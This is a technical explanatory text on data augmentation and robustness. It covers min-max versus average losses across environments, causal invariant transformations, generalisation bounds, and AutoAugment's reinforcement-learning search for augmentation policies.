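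| Share of draws from B | Solution | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average at the true 90/10 proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | θ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | θ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | θ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Sampling A and B equally recovers the min-max solution, even though the program never computes a maximum. Sampling B too often shifts the large loss to A. The sampling distribution therefore determines which cases are protected from a large loss. Whoever writes an augmentation policy makes this choice by setting its probabilities and magnitudes, even if they think of them as technical settings.

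Equal sampling works here because the two losses have the same shape, but it does not work in general. If the loss in B were $4(\theta-1)^2$, the min-max solution would be $\theta=\tfrac23$, with a loss of about 0.44 in both environments. Equal sampling would give $\theta=0.8$ and a loss of 0.64 in A. To recover the min-max solution, the program would have to draw B exactly one third of the time, and finding that fraction requires first solving the min-max problem or something equivalent.

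Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, illustrate the same trade-off with a linear classifier and two groups, a majority and a minority, whose correct decision boundaries differ. Minimising the average error gives 97% accuracy for the majority and 58% for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two groups' losses gives 83% and 82%. Słowik and Bottou report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but these figures match the plain mean of the two groups, which ignores their sizes. Overall accuracy would fall if the majority made up more than about 63% of the population. At 90%, it would fall from about 93% to 83%.

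### When the two objectives agree

If a single model is best in every environment, it minimises both the maximum and the average, whatever the sampling probabilities, so the choice between them makes no difference. A model with zero loss everywhere is the clearest case. Since losses are not negative, an average of zero means zero loss in every environment with positive probability. Large networks often come close to this on their training data. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ordinary training can find an invariant predictor when some candidate fits the data from every environment perfectly, but add that this would take data from a great many environments.

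The objectives also agree, under suitable conditions, if the sampling probabilities are those of the min-max solution. Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise in their weighted-average proposition. For a finite set of training environments, they minimise $\max_e\,(R_e(g)-r_e)$, where $R_e(g)$ is the loss in environment $e$ and $r_e$ is a fixed baseline. The baseline can keep a very noisy environment from dominating the maximum. If every baseline is zero, this is the ordinary min-max problem.

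The proof rewrites the maximum as a ceiling $M$ that no environment may exceed:

$$\min_{g,\,M}\ M\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_e(g)-r_e\le M\ \text{ for every } e$$

Constrained problems of this type have a standard treatment, which attaches a multiplier $\lambda_e\ge0$ to each constraint and combines everything into one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(g,M,\lambda)=M+\sum_e\lambda_e\bigl(R_e(g)-r_e-M\bigr)$$

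At a solution that meets the regularity conditions (differentiable losses and well-behaved constraints), the derivatives of $L$ with respect to $M$ and the model's parameters are zero. The derivative with respect to $M$ gives $\sum_e\lambda_e=1$, so the multipliers are a set of probabilities. The derivative with respect to the parameters gives

$$\sum_e\lambda_e\,\nabla R_e(g)=0$$

which means that the min-max solution is a stationary point of the average loss with weights $\lambda_e$. Any environment whose loss stays below the ceiling has a multiplier of zero. In the example with A and B, the gradients at $\theta=0.5$ are 1 and −1, and they cancel only if both weights are 0.5.

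If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, a stationary point is a global minimum. Sampling with the right weights then leads to the min-max solution, provided that only one point minimises the weighted average. This condition fails for the losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Their equally weighted average is 0.5 everywhere, so minimising it does not favour the min-max solution, $\theta=0.5$, over any other value.

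In the earlier example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ from Arjovsky and colleagues, no weighting of the two training environments gives the causal predictor. Least squares on any mixture of them gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $v/(v+1)$, where $v$ is the average noise variance. Because $v$ is between 10 and 20, the coefficient stays between 0.91 and 0.95, while the causal coefficient is 0.

### Stationary points that are not minima

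Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou prove a version of the proposition for this case that covers every local minimum of the min-max problem. They assume only that the losses are differentiable at the solution, and don't need the extra condition on the constraints. But they also show that one of these local minima can be a local maximum of the weighted average.

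For example, let the two losses be $\sqrt{1+\theta}$ and $\sqrt{1-\theta}$, for $\theta$ between −1 and 1. One rises with $\theta$ and the other falls, so the larger of the two is smallest at $\theta=0$, where both equal 1. A weighted average of the losses is stationary there only if the weights are equal, and the equally weighted average has its maximum there, falling to about 0.71 at either end. So no sampling distribution makes $\theta=0$ a minimum of the average. Gradient descent on the average would move away from this min-max solution to one of the ends, where the worst loss is about 1.41.

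Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens often in large networks. They cite measurements in which the loss surface along the training path was nearly flat except in a few directions, where it curved upwards. They add that the efficient algorithms for min-max training, which repeatedly raise the weight of the environments with high losses, fail at the same points. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm does not differ substantially from minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture. Their argument concerns which solutions training can reach, and it does not imply that an arbitrary mixture will work.

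Słowik and Bottou's results extend to infinite families of distributions, such as one for every angle of rotation. The main extra requirement is that the distributions don't spread out without limit, which images satisfy because pixel values have a fixed range. The min-max solution is then a stationary point of the average loss under a single training distribution, which may be a limit of mixtures. This seems to suggest that the right data augmentation would make networks robust even to adversarial perturbations, but Słowik and Bottou caution that the right distribution depends on every detail of the set of perturbations. Perturbations just outside a set that is too narrow may still fool the network, while a set that is too broad includes changes that would confuse people too, and these can dominate the maximum.

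### Sampling probabilities as tolerances

The min-max solution, used so far as the standard for judging the average, also has a weakness. Suppose one environment contains only photographs from a faulty camera, so that every model has a high loss there. The maximum is then always the loss in that environment, and minimizing it will allow large increases in the other losses for a tiny improvement on the bad photographs. Strong blur or heavy noise in a set of augmentations could have the same effect.

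Baselines correct for this by allowing some environments a higher loss than others. Słowik and Bottou prove that baselines also connect the two objectives in the other direction. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the average loss for some mixture, it is also a local minimum of $\max_e\,(R_e(\theta)-r_e)$ with baselines $r_e=R_e(\theta^*)$. No small change to $\theta^*$ can lower the average, so at least one loss in the mixture does not fall. The largest excess over the baselines, which is zero at $\theta^*$, therefore cannot be negative nearby.

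In the example of A and B, sampling at 90/10 gives the same solution as minimising

$$\max\bigl\{\theta^2-0.01,\ (\theta-1)^2-0.81\bigr\}$$

Sampling in these proportions amounts to accepting a loss of 0.81 in B as readily as a loss of 0.01 in A, a tolerance few people would choose deliberately. Słowik and Bottou argue that baselines may be better than weights for specifying acceptable differences in performance, because baselines have natural reference points.

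One such reference point is the lowest loss that the same type of model can reach when trained for one environment alone. With these baselines, the maximum measures how much worse a shared model does than a specialised one. No shared model can beat a specialised model in its own environment, so if the specialised model's loss is unacceptable, neither reweighting nor min-max training will help, and the remedy is better data or a better model. Training a specialised model for each environment is practical for a handful of environments, but not for the huge number of possible adversarial perturbations, as Słowik and Bottou acknowledge.

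### Transforming only the examples near the boundary

Schölkopf and colleagues cited work on support vector machines when they proposed a "suitably chosen" subset. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, so retraining without the other examples would not move it. Similarly, in the min-max problem, only the environments with the largest loss receive any weight, and the multipliers for the rest are zero.

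Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (1997), used this property to save computation. They trained a machine on the original data, transformed only its support vectors, and trained a second machine on the transformed copies. They used 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with one classifier for each of the ten digits, and shifted the images by one pixel in four directions. Each classifier had between 757 and 3,053 support vectors, about 2,000 on average, so the second machine needed about 8,000 shifted images per digit instead of 240,000. The test error fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, which is about 40 fewer mistakes. The improvement varied by digit, with errors for 3 falling from 32 to 21 and those for 4 staying at 30.

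Total training time doubled, and classification became about half as fast because many of the shifted copies became support vectors of the second machine. Approximating the boundary with far fewer vectors then made the machine 22 times faster than the original, with an error of 1.1%.

The argument for transforming only the support vectors is heuristic. An example far from the boundary can end up close to it after a transformation, especially a large one, but the procedure would never transform it. With one-pixel shifts, this risk is small. The paper also doesn't compare the result with a machine trained on shifted copies of all 60,000 images. The test digits were ordinary, so the gain is in average accuracy, not in accuracy under the worst shift. The work shows that augmenting only a few per cent of the examples can help, but it doesn't establish how close the result is to a min-max solution.

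### A sufficient set of transformations

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, select transformations instead of examples, and they do prove a result about the worst case. They assume that the outcome depends on the input only through some causal feature $v(X)$, such as the shape of an animal:

$$Y=m(v(X),\eta)$$

Here $m$ is an unknown function and $\eta$ is random noise, independent of $v(X)$. Both $m$ and the distribution of $\eta$ are the same in every environment. Everything else about the input may change, including its relation to $\eta$. The set of environments contains every distribution that fits this description.

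If $v$ were known, data from a single environment would be enough to find a min-max solution. The best prediction from $v(X)$ alone is the same in every environment, because the outcome depends on $v(X)$ in the same way everywhere. For each environment where other features help, the set also contains one with the same causal features where the rest of the input adds no information, so no model can do better there than the prediction from $v(X)$. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* similarly relies on an environment where the invariant features are sufficient, and shows that the invariant predictor then solves the worst-case problem for squared loss.

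In practice $v$ is unknown, but people often know some changes that leave it alone. Wang and colleagues call $T$ a causal invariant transformation if $v(T(x))=v(x)$ for every input. They prove that the best predictors from $v(X)$ are among the solutions of

$$\min_g\ \sup_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_s}\left[\mathrm{loss}(Y,g(T(X)))\right]$$

where $P_s$ is the single training environment and $T$ ranges over all such transformations. (The supremum, sup, is the maximum, or the least upper bound if there is no maximum.) If the problem has only one solution, solving it gives a model that is also optimal over the whole set of environments. The transformed data need not cover every environment. For example, if the noise is independent of the whole input in the training data, no transformation of the input can make the two dependent, though other environments in the set may have such a dependence.

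This result replaces unseen environments with transformations of the available data, but it keeps the maximum. Replacing the maximum with an average relies on the model being invariant. If a model gives exactly the same output for $x$ and $T(x)$ for every transformation $T$ in the set, its loss is the same under all of them, so the average loss equals the maximum for any sampling probabilities.

The complete set of causal invariant transformations is enormous and includes, for instance, every way of replacing the background of a photograph. Wang and colleagues show that a model generalises to the other environments if it is invariant to a suitable subset of these transformations, which they call a causal essential set. Repeated application helps explain why a small subset can be enough. If rotating an image by one degree never changes a model's output, then 90 such rotations don't change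 it either. This requires exact invariance, because if each rotation changed the output by 0.01, 90 rotations could change it by 0.9.

Wang and colleagues therefore train with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on an original image and on its transformed version, whereas ordinary augmentation only adds the loss on the transformed version. Some transformations come from prior knowledge. For others, they train CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, on the available environments. They report better accuracy in unseen environments, including on PACS, even with only a few transformations.

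The guarantee depends on the transformations being correct, and it is easy to choose incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues give rotating or flipping a handwritten digit as an example of a change that keeps its causal meaning, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. No one can confirm from the data alone that a few pixel operations form a causal essential set, because that depends on the unknown feature $v$.

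### When augmentation is not the best use of transformed data

Valid transformations can still make a model worse if it lacks the flexibility to fit the transformed examples. Suppose the true relation is $y=|x|$, every real input is positive, and the model is $\hat y=wx$. With $w=1$, the model is perfect on every real example. Changing the sign of $x$ leaves $|x|$ unchanged, so the transformation is valid. But if augmentation changes the sign of $x$ in half the training copies, the squared loss is proportional to $1+w^2$. This is minimized at $w=0$, which gives the wrong output for every real input. The min-max solution over the original and sign-changed data is also $w=0$. The harm here comes from training the model to be accurate on inputs that never occur, whether the loss is averaged or maximized over the transformations.

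Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study this kind of problem for classifiers in general. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory asks how many examples a learner needs to reach a low error with high probability. Shao and colleagues distinguish the following cases:

- Some candidate classifier fits all the augmented data.
- Some candidate fits the original data and those transformed examples that could occur naturally, but perhaps not the others.
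- No candidate need fit even the original data.

When no candidate is sure to fit all the augmented data, an algorithm must distinguish original from transformed examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Ordinary data augmentation treats them alike, so it cannot be optimal. In the example above, an algorithm that distinguished the original inputs could have kept $w=1$. If some candidate does fit all the augmented data, the distinction is unnecessary, but Shao and colleagues find that data augmentation is still not optimal. They propose optimal algorithms and two measures of complexity that determine how many examples learning requires.

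These results concern the best guarantee any algorithm could have, and don't imply that augmentation usually does worse than training without it. A modern network can also fit far more complex functions than a straight line through the origin, so the most favourable case is a reasonable first guess for mild transformations of photographs.

### Bounds on the augmented expected risk

A different kind of theory asks how well the average over augmented training examples predicts the loss on new, untransformed data. Bouyahia and colleagues bound the expected difference between the two. Suppose there are $m$ training examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$, and training uses the same $n$ random transformations on each. Let $S$ be the training set, $E$ the set of transformations drawn, $W$ the learned parameters, and $P_\pi$ the distribution of the augmented examples. Their bound is

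$$\rho\left(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\pi)}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}\,I(S;W)}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\,I^{Z_i}(E;W)}\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ reflects how widely the loss varies and can be set to ½ for losses between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the augmented distribution is from the original one. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much information the learned parameters contain about the training set, so it is high when a model memorises its data. The last term measures how much information they contain about the particular transformations that the program drew.

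If there are finitely many transformations, say 60, the last term is at most $\rho\sqrt{2\ln 60/n}$. For losses between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.45 with 10 draws and 0.045 with 1,000. The divergence term doesn't shrink with more data or more draws. It disappears only if the augmentation leaves the distribution unchanged, or if the model is meant to work on augmented inputs.

The bound can be loose. If a policy leaves half the images unchanged, the divergence is at most $\ln 2$, which only limits the first term to 0.59, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

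Bouyahia and colleagues relate all the terms to the strength of the augmentation. They define a "group diameter" as the largest average distance that the random transformations move any one input. Stronger augmentation reduces the model's dependence on individual examples but increases the mismatch with the original data. They calculate this tradeoff exactly for estimating the mean of Gaussian data from noisy copies. In one dimension, when the added noise has the same variance as the data, the divergence term is about $0.44\,\rho$. As the noise increases, the divergence term grows without limit and the term for dependence on the data tends to zero.

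Bouyahia and colleagues also estimated the terms for small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, with random rotations and shifts. The estimated bound followed the measured gap and was dominated by the divergence term. They describe moderate augmentation as tightening the bound, but according to the caption to their results, the bound rises consistently with augmentation strength and the information terms stay relatively stable. The evidence for an optimal intermediate strength is therefore weaker than the theory suggests.

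The bound does not limit the worst-case risk, because every quantity in it is an average over the policy's draws. Even the group diameter, which takes the maximum over inputs, averages over transformations. With losses between 0 and 1, a model could fail completely on a transformation drawn with probability 0.001 and add only 0.001 to the augmented expected risk.

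## How does reinforcement learning search for augmentations?

In the examples so far, a person chose the augmentation policy's probabilities and magnitudes, which determine the cases that training protects from a large loss. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automates this choice. Its search draws thousands of policies, trains a small network under each one, and uses the network's accuracy on held-out images to decide which policies to try next. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) describes AutoAugment as the first automated augmentation model and the foundation for later ones.

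### Two nested problems

The inner problem is the familiar one of minimising the augmented expected risk. A program takes an augmentation policy $\pi$ and trains a network $g_\theta$ on randomly transformed images. The outer problem is to find the policy whose trained network is most accurate on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that training never uses. Cubuk and colleagues describe both levels in words. Written out, they are

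$$\theta^{*}(\pi)=\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{loss}(y,g_\theta(t(x)))\right]$$

$$\pi^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ R(\pi),\qquad R(\pi)=\text{accuracy of } g_{\theta^{*}(\pi)}\text{ on } D_{\text{val}}$$

The outer level needs separate data. If the program chose the policy with the lowest training loss, it would usually pick one that leaves the images unchanged, because untransformed images are the easiest to fit.

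### A gradient for a reward without derivatives

Gradient descent cannot solve the outer problem directly. The choice of operation has no derivative, because there is nothing halfway between rotating an image and inverting its colours. Accuracy doesn't provide a useful gradient either, because it counts correct answers and so stays constant under tiny changes to the network's weights, then jumps. The difficulty remains even when the settings are continuous. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018) point out in *Learning To Simulate* that gradient methods for nested problems need a smooth, twice-differentiable inner problem, and that drawing the training data at random from a distribution that depends on the settings is a further obstacle.

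Reinforcement learning avoids the derivative by trying actions, measuring a numerical reward for each, and making the better-rewarded actions more likely. In AutoAugment, the action is to output a complete augmentation policy, and the reward is $R(\pi)$. A small neural network called the controller, with parameters $\omega$, assigns a probability $p_\omega(\pi)$ to every policy in the search space. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" normally means the rule for choosing actions, which here is the controller. The term "policy gradient" comes from that usage.) The probabilities change smoothly with $\omega$ even though the policies are discrete, so the program can maximise the expected reward

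$$J(\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p_\omega}[R(\pi)]=\sum_\pi p_\omega(\pi)\,R(\pi)$$

With the augmented expected risk, the gradient could simply move inside the expectation, because the distribution of the transformations did not depend on the network's parameters. Here the distribution depends on $\omega$ and the reward of a given policy does not, so only the probabilities have to be differentiated:

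$$\nabla_\omega J=\sum_\pi R(\pi)\,\nabla_\omega p_\omega(\pi)=\sum_\pi p_\omega(\pi)\,R(\pi)\,\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p_\omega}\left[R(\pi)\,\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(\pi)\right]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Since the result is again an expectation, $K$ randomly drawn policies give an unbiased estimate of it:

$$\nabla_\omega J\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(R(\pi_k)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(\pi_k)$$

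Williams published this rule in 1992 as REINFORCE. It only requires measuring the reward. The baseline $b$ is typically a running average of earlier rewards. Subtracting it can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. The expected gradient stays the same because $\sum_\pi p_\omega(\pi)\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(\pi)=\nabla_\omega\sum_\pi p_\omega(\pi)=\nabla_\omega 1=0$.

For example, suppose there are only two policies, A with a reward of 0.80 and B with a reward of 0.70, and the controller draws A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\omega})$. At $\omega=0$, both have probability 0.5, and the true gradient of the expected reward is 0.025. Without a baseline, drawing A gives an estimate of 0.40 and drawing B gives −0.35. These average to 0.025, but each is about 15 times the true value in magnitude. With a baseline of $b=0.75$, either draw gives exactly 0.025.

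### The search space

A policy in AutoAugment has five sub-policies, and each sub-policy applies two operations in a fixed order. The table lists the 16 operations, with ranges for images of 331 by 331 pixels.

| Operations | Range of magnitudes |
|---|---|
| ShearX, ShearY (slant the image) | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| TranslateX, TranslateY (shift it) | −150 to 150 pixels |
| Rotate | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness | 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 changes nothing |
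| Solarize (invert pixels above a threshold) | threshold from 0 to 256 |
| Posterize (use fewer bits per pixel) | 4 to 8 bits |
| AutoContrast, Equalize, Invert | none |
| Cutout (cover a random square with grey) | side of 0 to 60 pixels |
| SamplePairing (blend in another training image) | weight of 0 to 0.4 |

Cubuk and colleagues divide each range into 10 evenly spaced magnitudes and allow 11 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One operation therefore has $16\times10\times11=1{,}760$ settings, a sub-policy has about 3.1 million, and a policy with ten operations has $1{,}760^{10}\approx2.9\times10^{32}$. Many of these policies are duplicates, because the order of the five sub-policies makes no difference, three operations ignore their magnitude, and an operation with probability 0 does nothing. Even without the duplicates, there are too many policies for any program to try more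 than a tiny fraction.

Much of the prior knowledge about labels is in the table rather than in the search. Rotation stops at 30 degrees, so it cannot turn a 6 into a 9. But the limits are not always safe, and Yang and colleagues warn that a large vertical shift can move the object entirely out of view. SamplePairing blends up to 40% of a second image into the first and keeps the first image's label. Few real photographs look like the result, so it hardly qualifies as an intervention. The table contains no flips. Cubuk and colleagues add horizontal flips by hand for everyday objects but not for house numbers, where a mirrored digit would be wrong.

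### One sub-policy and one house number

One policy that the search found for house numbers begins with the sub-policy "ShearX with probability 0.9 and magnitude 7, then Invert with probability 0.8". Given a photograph of a dark 4 on a white wall, the program first slants the image sideways with probability 0.9. A shear of 0.2, for instance, moves the top row of a 32-pixel image about six pixels relative to the bottom row. The program then independently decides, with probability 0.8, whether to invert every pixel, which would give a pale 4 on a dark wall, and the label stays "4" whichever operations are applied.

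The two draws produce a slanted and inverted image 72% of the time and leave the original unchanged only 2% of the time. Each operation has the same magnitude whenever it applies. The program draws all five sub-policies equally often, so in 120 passes through the data it chooses this one for the photograph about 24 times, and about 17 of those produce an image that is both slanted and inverted.

### The search loop

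For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cubuk and colleagues searched with only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. They report that the resulting policies don't seem sensitive to this number. The search repeats the following steps:

1. The controller, a recurrent network with 100 hidden units, makes 30 choices in sequence: the type, probability and magnitude of each of the ten operations. Each choice is a random draw from a softmax output (a list of probabilities that sum to one), and the result is part of the input for the next choice.
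2. A new child model, a 40-layer network, trains from scratch on the 4,000 images for 120 epochs, or passes through the data, under the chosen policy.
3. The program measures the child's accuracy on the validation set, and this is the reward.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that keeps a single update from changing the probabilities too much, adjusts the controller. The baseline is a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each step, and a small bonus for varied choices encourages exploration.

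After trying about 15,000 policies, the program merges the five with the highest rewards into one policy of 25 sub-policies. Cubuk and colleagues use this merged policy to train much larger networks on the full dataset, and they discard the controller and the child models.

The probability of a policy is the product of the probabilities of its 30 choices, so its logarithm is a sum of 30 terms, and the same reward multiplies the gradient of every term. If a policy contains nine useful operations and one harmful one, a good score makes all ten more likely. The search can distinguish the harmful operation from the useful ones only by comparing many policies, which is one reason it needs thousands of child models.

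The child models also cannot be trained for much less time. Each image is augmented with only one sub-policy per epoch, and Cubuk and colleagues found that a child model needs more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from all five sub-policies. With a fixed amount of training time, more epochs on fewer images worked better than fewer epochs on more images.

Cubuk and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO for convenience. They suggest that evolutionary methods or versions of random search might work just as well, and they consider the search space their main contribution.

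### Error rates and computing time

The results date from 2018 and early 2019. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. ImageNet's top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The search times are estimates for one NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor from that period.

| Dataset | Previous best error | Error with AutoAugment | Search time (GPU hours) |
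|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.2% | 10.7% | 0 (CIFAR-10 policy) |
| SVHN | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 3.9% | 3.5% | 15,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0 (ImageNet policy) |

Some previous records came from other networks, so comparing augmentations on the same network better isolates their effect. On CIFAR-10, the network that reached 1.5% error with the learned policy had 2.7% error with ordinary flips and crops, and 2.3% with Cutout added. On the 10,000 test images, the learned policy therefore reduced the number of mistakes from about 230 with Cutout to 150. On ImageNet, it raised top-1 accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6% for a standard 50-layer network, but only from 83.1% to 83.5% for the strongest network.

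Cubuk and colleagues observe that the improvement is larger when there is less training data. This is true in percentage points. On the 4,000-image version of CIFAR-10, the learned policy reduced one network's error from 16.5% with Cutout to 14.1%, compared with a reduction from 3.1% to 2.6% for the same network on the full dataset. The relative reductions, however, are nearly equal, at 15% and 16%. On a 1,000-image version of SVHN, the same type of network had an error of 13.2% with ordinary training and 8.2% with the learned policy. Cutout alone raised the error to 32.5%, so a hand-picked augmentation that helps on one dataset can do serious harm on another.

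The 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 amount to about 20 minutes per child model, or nearly seven months on a single GPU. The ImageNet search took about an hour per child model, even though it used just 120 of the 1,000 classes and about 6,000 images. Policies drawn at random from the same space, which take less computation to produce, also lowered the error on CIFAR-10, though by less than the searched policies did.

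### Policies for different datasets

The searches favoured different operations on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the most common were Equalize, AutoContrast, Color and Brightness. Invert appears three times in the published policy, never with a probability above 0.1, and shears appear in two of the 25 sub-policies. On SVHN, 12 of the 25 sub-policies include Invert and 14 include a shear. Cubuk and colleagues find these choices plausible because house numbers are often skewed in photographs and the contrast between a number and its background matters more than the colour of either. The ImageNet policy uses mostly colour operations, but six of its sub-policies rotate images.

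The published ImageNet policy has 25 sub-policies, but only 20 are distinct because five repeat others exactly. Training samples each repeated sub-policy twice as often as the others. The top five policies from a search can evidently be very similar, so merging them gives less variety than 25 distinct sub-policies would.

A learned policy can also improve training on other datasets. Cubuk and colleagues applied the ImageNet policy, without a new search, to five smaller datasets with many similar classes, and trained a network from scratch on each. The policy lowered the error from 6.7% to 4.6% on flowers, from 13.5% to 11.0% on pets, from 9.1% to 7.3% on aircraft, from 6.4% to 5.2% on cars, and from 19.4% to 13.1% on Caltech-101, which contains everyday objects. They take this as evidence that the search does not merely overfit the dataset it ran on. The match between datasets still matters,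 since the CIFAR-10 policy helped only slightly on SVHN, and less than SVHN's own policy did.

Many practitioners now skip the search and reuse a published policy. For example, *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (2025) applies the published ImageNet policy unchanged, as a baseline, to every medical dataset it studies, and calls this common practice. The reward used to find that policy came from everyday photographs, so it carries no information about which changes are harmless in a medical image.

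### What the reward leaves out

The reward is the child model's validation accuracy, so it falls when an operation erases the label's features and gives the child poor training examples. The label-free selection rule of Ilse and colleagues lacked this check.

However, the validation images come from the same distribution as the training images. The inner level minimises an average over random transformations, and the outer level maximises an average over ordinary images. Neither level includes a maximum over environments, so the search does not optimise for the worst one.

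In the invented room example, suppose another policy reduces the bedroom error from 50% to 40% but raises the kitchen error from 2% to 4%. The worst error falls by ten points, but the average rises from 6.8% to 7.6%, so the controller makes this policy less likely. If the validation set has no bedrooms, the controller gets no signal about them.

The reward can penalise a valid intervention, because removing a misleading cue lowers accuracy on any validation set in which the cue still predicts the label. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label 85% of the time on average, while a model that uses only shape can reach just 75% accuracy because some labels are flipped. Randomising the hue would therefore lower validation accuracy by about ten points, and a controller trained on this reward would learn to avoid it. Yet hue changes were among the operations that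 Ilse and colleagues used to greatly raise accuracy in the held-out environment.

The policy gradient needs only one number for each policy, which could be the lowest accuracy over several environments instead of an average. This would require collecting labelled validation images from each of those environments, and the search could not detect failures in any others. Networks trained with AutoAugment lost comparatively little accuracy on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, although the search did not optimize for this.

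### Rewarding resemblance instead of accuracy

A year before AutoAugment, Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, had already used a policy gradient to learn sequences of transformations. Their reward was different. A user supplies a set of small operations, such as "rotate by five degrees" or "swap one noun", as arbitrary pieces of code, and a generator $G$ learns to string $L$ of them together. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to distinguish transformed examples from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it:

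$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\bigl(1-D(h_{\tau_L}\circ\dots\circ h_{\tau_1}(x))\bigr)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\log D(x')\right]$$

Here $h_{\tau_1},\dots,h_{\tau_L}$ are the chosen operations in order, $x$ and $x'$ are unlabelled examples, and $D$ outputs the estimated probability that an example is real. The generator is trained with a policy gradient because the operations don't have to be differentiable. No child model has to be trained, and the discriminator can score the example after every operation. The generator therefore gets feedback at each step, whereas AutoAugment's controller gets one number for 30 choices.

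The generator could satisfy the discriminator by rotating an example left and then right again. A second term in the objective therefore rewards sequences that move examples further from the originals.

Ratner and colleagues assume that a bad sequence of transformations makes an image of a plane unrecognisable and almost never turns it into a convincing car. They need this assumption because the discriminator doesn't use labels, so it can detect an unrecognisable image but not a 6 that has become a realistic 9.

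They compared two generators with the usual practice of applying the same operations in random order. One generator draws each operation independently, and the other, a recurrent network, bases each draw on the earlier operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the text task, where it gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | Random sequences | Independent generator | Recurrent generator |
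|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% of the labels | 77.5 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Finding employment relations in news text | 62.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Classifying breast tumours | 59.3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| The same, with added tumour operations | 53.7 | 59.9 | 62.7 |

The added operations in the last row cut out a tumour, rotate or shift it, and blend it into an image of benign tissue. When they were combined at random with zooms and rotations, they often ruined the image, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points. The recurrent generator learned to avoid those combinations and benefited from the new operations. In a test on handwritten digits, Ratner and colleagues included two shears so strong that they made almost every digit unrecognisable, and the generator nearly stopped using them.

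In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues report larger gains for their method, AutoAugment, than for the generators of Ratner and colleagues. The generators reduced the error of a 56-layer network from 7.7% to 6.0% and 5.6%, while AutoAugment reduced that of a 32-layer network from 7.7% to 4.5%. Augmentations found by rewarding accuracy thus seem to improve it more than those found by rewarding resemblance to real examples, but finding them also requires labels and thousands of child models. Rewarding resemblance also doesn't encourage a search for environments missing from the data.

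### Searching for simulator settings

Ruiz and colleagues used the same nested search to choose the settings of a simulator that renders traffic scenes. The settings control the length of the road, the frequency of cars and houses, the mix of five car types, and the weather. Changing the weather alters the simulated process before it produces an image, so it is literally an intervention, at least within the simulation. The simulator also computes the correct label for every pixel of the altered scene, so the labels always match the new image.

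The settings form a vector of continuous numbers $\psi$. The program draws them from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\omega$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.05, for which $\nabla_\omega\log p_\omega(\psi)=(\psi-\omega)/\sigma^2$. With a step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+\eta\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-b)\,\frac{\psi_k-\omega}{\sigma^2}$$

For each of the $K$ draws, the simulator generates a dataset, a network trains on it, and $R_k$ is the network's score on the validation set. The mean moves towards settings that scored above the baseline and away from those that scored below it.

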